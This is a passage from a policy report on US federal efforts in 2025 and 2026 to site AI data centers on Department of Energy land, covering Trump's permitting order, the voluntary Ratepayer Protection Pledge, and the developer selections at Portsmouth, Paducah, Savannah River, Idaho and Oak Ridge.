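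The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained that agencies had ten days, until 2 August, to list existing exclusions that might help. The order also told them to work with the White House on new ones. Other sections let officials publish projects and their review schedules on an existing federal dashboard and direct the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise regulations under the main air, water and toxic waste laws. The order also calls for endangered species reviews that would each cover ten years of common construction work. Some of this resembles what Biden had asked for. For example, both presidents wanted the Army to see whether its general permits could cover data centers.

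Trump's order is vague about federal land, setting no number of sites and no date for leasing them. The Defense Department is to lease land competitively "as and when" its secretary sees fit. DOE and the Interior Department are to offer sites after consulting industry, and to consult the Commerce Department about which companies should get them. Interior could now offer land for the data centers themselves, whereas Biden had wanted to use its land mainly for power plants. The departments could still put conditions on power, cost or security in their leases, but the president no longer required them to.

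The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, called the AI action plan released the same day a major step forward. Critics feared harm to the climate and environment, especially on public land and formerly polluted sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Plan to Speed Permitting for AI Criticized Over Land Use* (2025). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that much of the order depended on changing existing regulations, which would take a long time and probably lead to lawsuits.

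### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Seven months later, when rising electricity bills had become a political problem, Trump returned to one of the conditions he had dropped. He announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March.

The text, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains five commitments:

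- Companies will "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers and pay its full cost.
- They will pay for the grid upgrades the data centers need.
- They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them even if they use less than planned.
- They will hire and train local workers.
- They will help keep the grid reliable, including by lending their backup generators during shortages where possible.

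The third commitment deals with the risk that a utility's remaining customers will have to pay for, say, a $1 billion power plant built for a data center that closes after five years or never opens. Biden's order might have covered this case by making tenants responsible for costs they imposed on utilities, but the pledge addresses it directly.

The pledge also applies wherever the companies build, while Biden's term would have applied only to the few data centers on federal sites. But the pledge has no clean power requirement. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a planned project in Ohio with 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation as complying with the pledge. Biden's terms would have required carbon capture at those gas plants.

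The biggest difference is that the pledge is not binding, whereas a cost term in a lease would have been a contractual obligation that the government could try to enforce. Trump's proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Federal Register, 2026), says in its introduction that the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household bills. But its two operative clauses only declare the pledge to be national policy and record that seven companies accepted it. They set no penalty and put no agency in charge of checking compliance.

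Some supporters liked that it was voluntary. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that favors lower taxes and less regulation, praised it for this in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). He thought companies should be free to decide whether to build power plants, pay for grid upgrades or negotiate rates.

Trump extended the pledge to utilities, developers and state officials on 23 July 2026. By then 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026). The EPA (2026) said the pledge would cover 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, though this figure gives little indication of how much protection those customers get.

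The protection depends mostly on the states, whose regulators can turn a promise into binding rates. Dozens of state legislatures and utility commissions had already moved to make data centers pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. On the day Duke Energy joined the pledge, North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked the utility to make its commitment enforceable (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*). Matthew Freedman of the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that technology companies were signing the pledge while opposing state efforts to hold them to it.

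Congress has tried to write parts of the pledge into law. The House passed a bill by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought it would largely reinforce what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Two weeks later, the bill stalled in the Senate, where it got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed. The Republican leader, John Thune, called it "common sense", while the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless" (Roll Call, 2026, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*). Schumer wanted a law that made data centers cover their own costs. The House bill would only have required states to consider such a rule, with a year to begin and two years to finish, and they could have rejected it.

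## How federal sites and developers were chosen

DOE began looking for data center sites in the spring of 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. It chose four sites that July and invited companies to compete for them, and a year later it announced developers for two. A fifth site, the former Portsmouth uranium plant in Ohio, is furthest along, although DOE did not choose it in July 2025. Its developer now plans to put most of the buildings on private land nearby.

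### Sixteen candidates

On 7 April 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) published a request for information, seeking companies' views but not bids. *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) lists 16 sites, most of them national laboratories. DOE cited Trump's January order on AI leadership as the policy behind the request and did not cite Biden's order.

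The plan still closely resembled Biden's. DOE wanted companies to start building by the end of 2025 and operating by the end of 2027, in line with Biden's timetable. It suggested that leases could require developers to pay all costs, including any that developers imposed on transmission line owners, and that payment in kind could count toward the total. DOE also planned to lease under the Atomic Energy Act, avoiding the ten-year limit in its other leasing statute.

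The clean power requirement was gone. DOE asked about nuclear reactors, geothermal power and batteries, but also about fossil fuel plants that were only "capture-ready", meaning the owner could add carbon capture later. Other questions covered the smallest workable plot, the preferred length of a lease, tribal treaty rights, and whether a data center could cut its power use at times in return for a faster grid connection. DOE asked what physical security and cybersecurity problems companies foresaw, but didn't ask about testing AI models.

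Few of the laboratories had room for a gigawatt-scale campus. Brookhaven in New York offered about 90 acres and Fermilab in Illinois about 110, far less than the 700 acres of the Pennsylvania project. But Argonne, also in Illinois, estimated that it could fit a gigawatt on 110 acres by 2028. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado proposed 100 megawatts, which a company could start on within the year.

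The largest sites were places where the government had once made or tested nuclear materials. DOE owned about 62,000 acres at Idaho National Laboratory. Its two closed uranium enrichment plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, had about 3,500 acres each, along with rail lines, river water and the remains of a very large power supply. DOE put Paducah's design capacity at up to 3 gigawatts and Portsmouth's at 2.2.

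Companies had 30 days to respond. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the nuclear weapons program, later said DOE had received "significant input" from AI companies, data center developers, energy developers and the public. DOE had said in advance it would not publish the responses as a collection, so it is hard to tell which sites companies wanted.

### Four sites, four competitions

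On 24 July 2025, the day after Trump replaced Biden's order, the Department of Energy chose Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, Paducah, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina as its first four sites for AI data centers. It chose them partly for their existing infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands*, though the same reasoning would have applied to Portsmouth.

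DOE then opened a separate competition for each site:

| Site | Opened | Land | First proposals due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 8 September 2025 | About 44,000 acres | 7 November 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | 30 September 2025 | Two parcels, of 95 and 150 acres | 1 December 2025 |
| Savannah River | 30 September 2025 | Ten tracts, 3,103 acres in all | 5 December 2025 |
| Paducah | 31 October 2025 | Parts of a site of about 3,550 acres | 30 January 2026 |

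The Department of Energy (DOE) gives the Oak Ridge date in *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). The Paducah date is from Perkins Coie, although DOE later dated the Paducah call to November. Biden had wanted the bidding to open by 31 March, so even the first competition opened more than five months late.

The rules on cost were similar at Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River. The tenant would pay to build, run and eventually remove the project, and would have to arrange its own grid connection. At Idaho, DOE wanted rent mainly in cash, though applicants could offer in-kind payment. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) explained that DOE provided no money through the competition but encouraged companies to look into its separate loan programs. Applicants could therefore borrow from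 the government and still meet the requirement to pay for their projects.

DOE let bidders choose their power source. According to Perkins Coie, all four solicitations favored innovative technologies such as nuclear and geothermal. Companies could propose a data center with its own power supply, a data center first with the power plants to follow, or power plants alone. The second option suited developers who wanted to open quickly, since they could start on grid power while a reactor was still years away.

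DOE judged proposals on technological readiness, financial strength and plans for permits. At Oak Ridge, it gave the most weight to the return to the government and the bidder's finances, and the least to the project itself, according to a summary by Sweetspot, a site that lists government contracts. Biden's criteria had included wages, public health and other customers' electricity bills. DOE's announcements for Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River don't mention any of these criteria, or any duty to protect model weights or let the government test models.

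The Idaho terms left little time to meet the 2027 target. DOE expected to announce its choice on 19 December 2025. It then allowed 6 to 18 months for design, permits and financing, and one to two years for construction, followed by an operating lease of at least ten years. Even a company that signed a lease on the day of the announcement would have opened its data center between mid-2027 and mid-2029.

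### How Portsmouth got ahead

In mid-February 2026, the Trump administration announced a data center at Portsmouth as part of a trade deal under which Japan had committed to invest $550 billion in the United States. On 20 March, cabinet members and executives broke ground at the site with SB Energy, a subsidiary of SoftBank. The company planned a 10 GW campus, more than four times the capacity DOE had listed for Portsmouth a year earlier. It also planned 10 GW of new generation to power the campus, including 9.2 GW from gas.

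According to the Department of Energy's March announcement, Japanese funding for the gas plants totals $33.3 billion. SB Energy agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and substations with the utility AEP Ohio. The company would also pay for faster cleanup of the old plant and give $40 million to nearby communities, according to a fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026).

DOE has not explained why Portsmouth moved ahead of the four sites DOE had chosen, but the most likely reason is that Portsmouth had a developer and a promise of money. DOE's Portsmouth announcement mentions no competition for the site, whereas its later announcement for Paducah cites the request for offers. Bidding for Paducah had closed only seven weeks before the Portsmouth groundbreaking. SB Energy had begun surveying private parcels around the Portsmouth plant in late 2025, while companies were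 still writing proposals for the other sites.

Skipping a competition saves time, but it leaves the government without rival bids to compare. The fact sheet says DOE "is leasing" land to an SB Energy affiliate but gives no signing date, rent or length of lease. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the cleanup money and transmission lines are a good return for the land.

### A federal project on mostly private land

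The Department of Energy (DOE) expected development to begin on 189 acres of its own land (DOE, *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site*, 2026). Two months after the groundbreaking, SB Energy applied to Ohio's environmental agency for a permit to build a 10 GW complex on about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland. When asked whether it was planning two such complexes, the company said there would be one, spread over the federal and private land, and that it had not decided how much would go on each (Forster, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, 2026).

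SB Energy has since told investors that it expects to build a substantial majority of the campus's 17 buildings off DOE property, according to a company filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that Salley (2026) cites in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*. In *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to the federal council that coordinates permits for large projects, SB Energy describes about 2,700 acres of private land and states that it was not asking DOE for any help with permits.

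Although the project was on private land, it still needed federal review. SB Energy wanted to fill streams and wetlands, which required a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers and therefore a review under NEPA. In late September, the permitting council reported a delay because the company had redrawn the project to avoid a cultural site. By November, the area in the state application had shrunk to less than 500 acres. SB Energy said that there were several reasons for the change and that it still planned 10 GW, some of it outside that application (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*).

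SB Energy would owe no property tax on the federal land, but Pike County is prepared to offer a similar exemption on private land. A term sheet published by Pike County (2026) would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in return for payments totaling $1.5 billion. Of that, $120 million is due by September 2029, whether or not any building is running. The rest comes to about $5.4 million a year for each building the company completes. If SB Energy stopped after nine buildings, the county and its schools would get about $850 million.

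County commissioners approved the term sheet on 18 November 2026, hours after negotiators finished it at 1:30 a.m. Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*, reported that the commissioners had not seen the whole document before the meeting. The vote was not binding, and the county's lawyer said no money would arrive until the parties signed a final agreement.

Opposition in Ohio goes beyond this project. Newsday (2026) reported that a few days before the groundbreaking, rural residents filed a petition to put a constitutional ban on very large data centers on the statewide ballot. Portsmouth may be an easier place to build than most because its neighbors lived for decades beside a plant that used huge amounts of power and water, though that argument is weaker for the surrounding farmland.

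### OpenAI moves in

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI agreed to become the tenant. Its lease is with SB Energy, not the government, and SB Energy will build, own and run the data center. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gives the lease's length as ten years, but the joint release from SB Energy (2026) and Nvidia gives it as 20, as does *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that worked on the deal.

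OpenAI is taking about 8 GW of computing capacity, which counts only the electricity for the computers. The 10 GW for the whole campus also includes cooling and other overheads. OpenAI (2026) expects construction to last until 2032 and the project to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones.

Nvidia will supply the chips and is guaranteeing up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments. It has also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The guarantee makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow, but leaves Nvidia with a large share of the risk if demand for computing falls short. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that this was circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease.

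The power supply is much less certain than the tenant. In its permitting notice, SB Energy said that the Commerce Department had awarded funding for the gas plants under the Japan deal. But in its investor filing, the company says that "no binding or non-binding agreement has been executed" between it and any government body on funding, building or running them, according to the investor newsletter *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The investor filing is probably the better guide, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. An amendment on 19 November still described the plants as "not yet financed or constructed".

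State approval is at an early stage too. Ohio's siting board has scheduled hearings for 10 December 2026 and 6 January 2027 on a first gas plant of 1.77 GW. By mid-November, nobody had filed a formal application for a second plant, of 5 GW, or applied to build the gas pipeline. AEP's main transmission line was further along, and the existing lines have some spare capacity because the uranium plant no longer uses them. The first buildings could therefore open before the gas plants, but the full campus would need a lot of new generation.

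Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared ground near the first two building sites but no foundations. SB Energy said in mid-November that grading was starting on a limited area and it would begin building the first 800 megawatts before the end of the year. It expects to open that capacity in phases starting in 2028. SB Energy had planned to sell shares to the public, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the sale might be delayed into 2027.

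### What became of the four

DOE announced its first selection from the competitions on 20 July 2026, more than seven months after proposals were due. NNSA (2026) selected Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River. Amentum proposes a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site generation, using gas at first and nuclear power later. NNSA stressed that the selection was not a final lease. Its announcement does not give an opening date or identify an AI company as a tenant.

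Nine days later, DOE announced a larger project at Paducah. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and run a 1.8 GW campus, and the power company NextEra Energy will build 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, at or near the site. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected completion date. DOE did not say how many hours the batteries could supply power, so it's hard to know how much gas they could replace.

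Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the agreement to supply Paducah with power. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who lobbied for the project, said that local and state officials strongly supported it. The tenants will occupy the site during a cleanup that DOE expects to finish in 2065 at a cost of about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

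DOE's preference for nuclear and geothermal power had little effect on the first projects' power sources. The projects at Portsmouth, Savannah River and Paducah are all planned to start with gas, and only Savannah River's announcement includes a later move to nuclear.

DOE does not appear to have announced a developer for Idaho or Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) allowed further applications at Idaho after the November deadline, so the lack of news doesn't mean the competition there has failed. Idaho is also where DOE most wanted new reactors, which take longer to finance and license than gas plants. Oak Ridge's parcels may be too small, since neither is much larger than the plots the smaller laboratories had offered.

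### Where DOE's sites stood in early December 2026

The Army's call for data center proposals and the Boulder City request to the Interior Department are separate from DOE's competitions, which cover only DOE sites.

| Site | Developer | Size | Power source | Legal status | Expected first operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 GW, mostly on private land | 9.2 GW of gas planned, plus grid power | DOE says it is leasing land to an SB Energy affiliate; terms not public | 2028 |
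| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW on site, gas first and nuclear later | Selected for negotiation; no final lease announced | No date given |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developers selected; power agreement needs state approval | No date given; construction to finish in 2031 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | Not set | Nuclear favored | Open to applications from September 2025 | No date given |
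| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None announced | Not set | Not set | Proposals were due in December 2025 | No date given |
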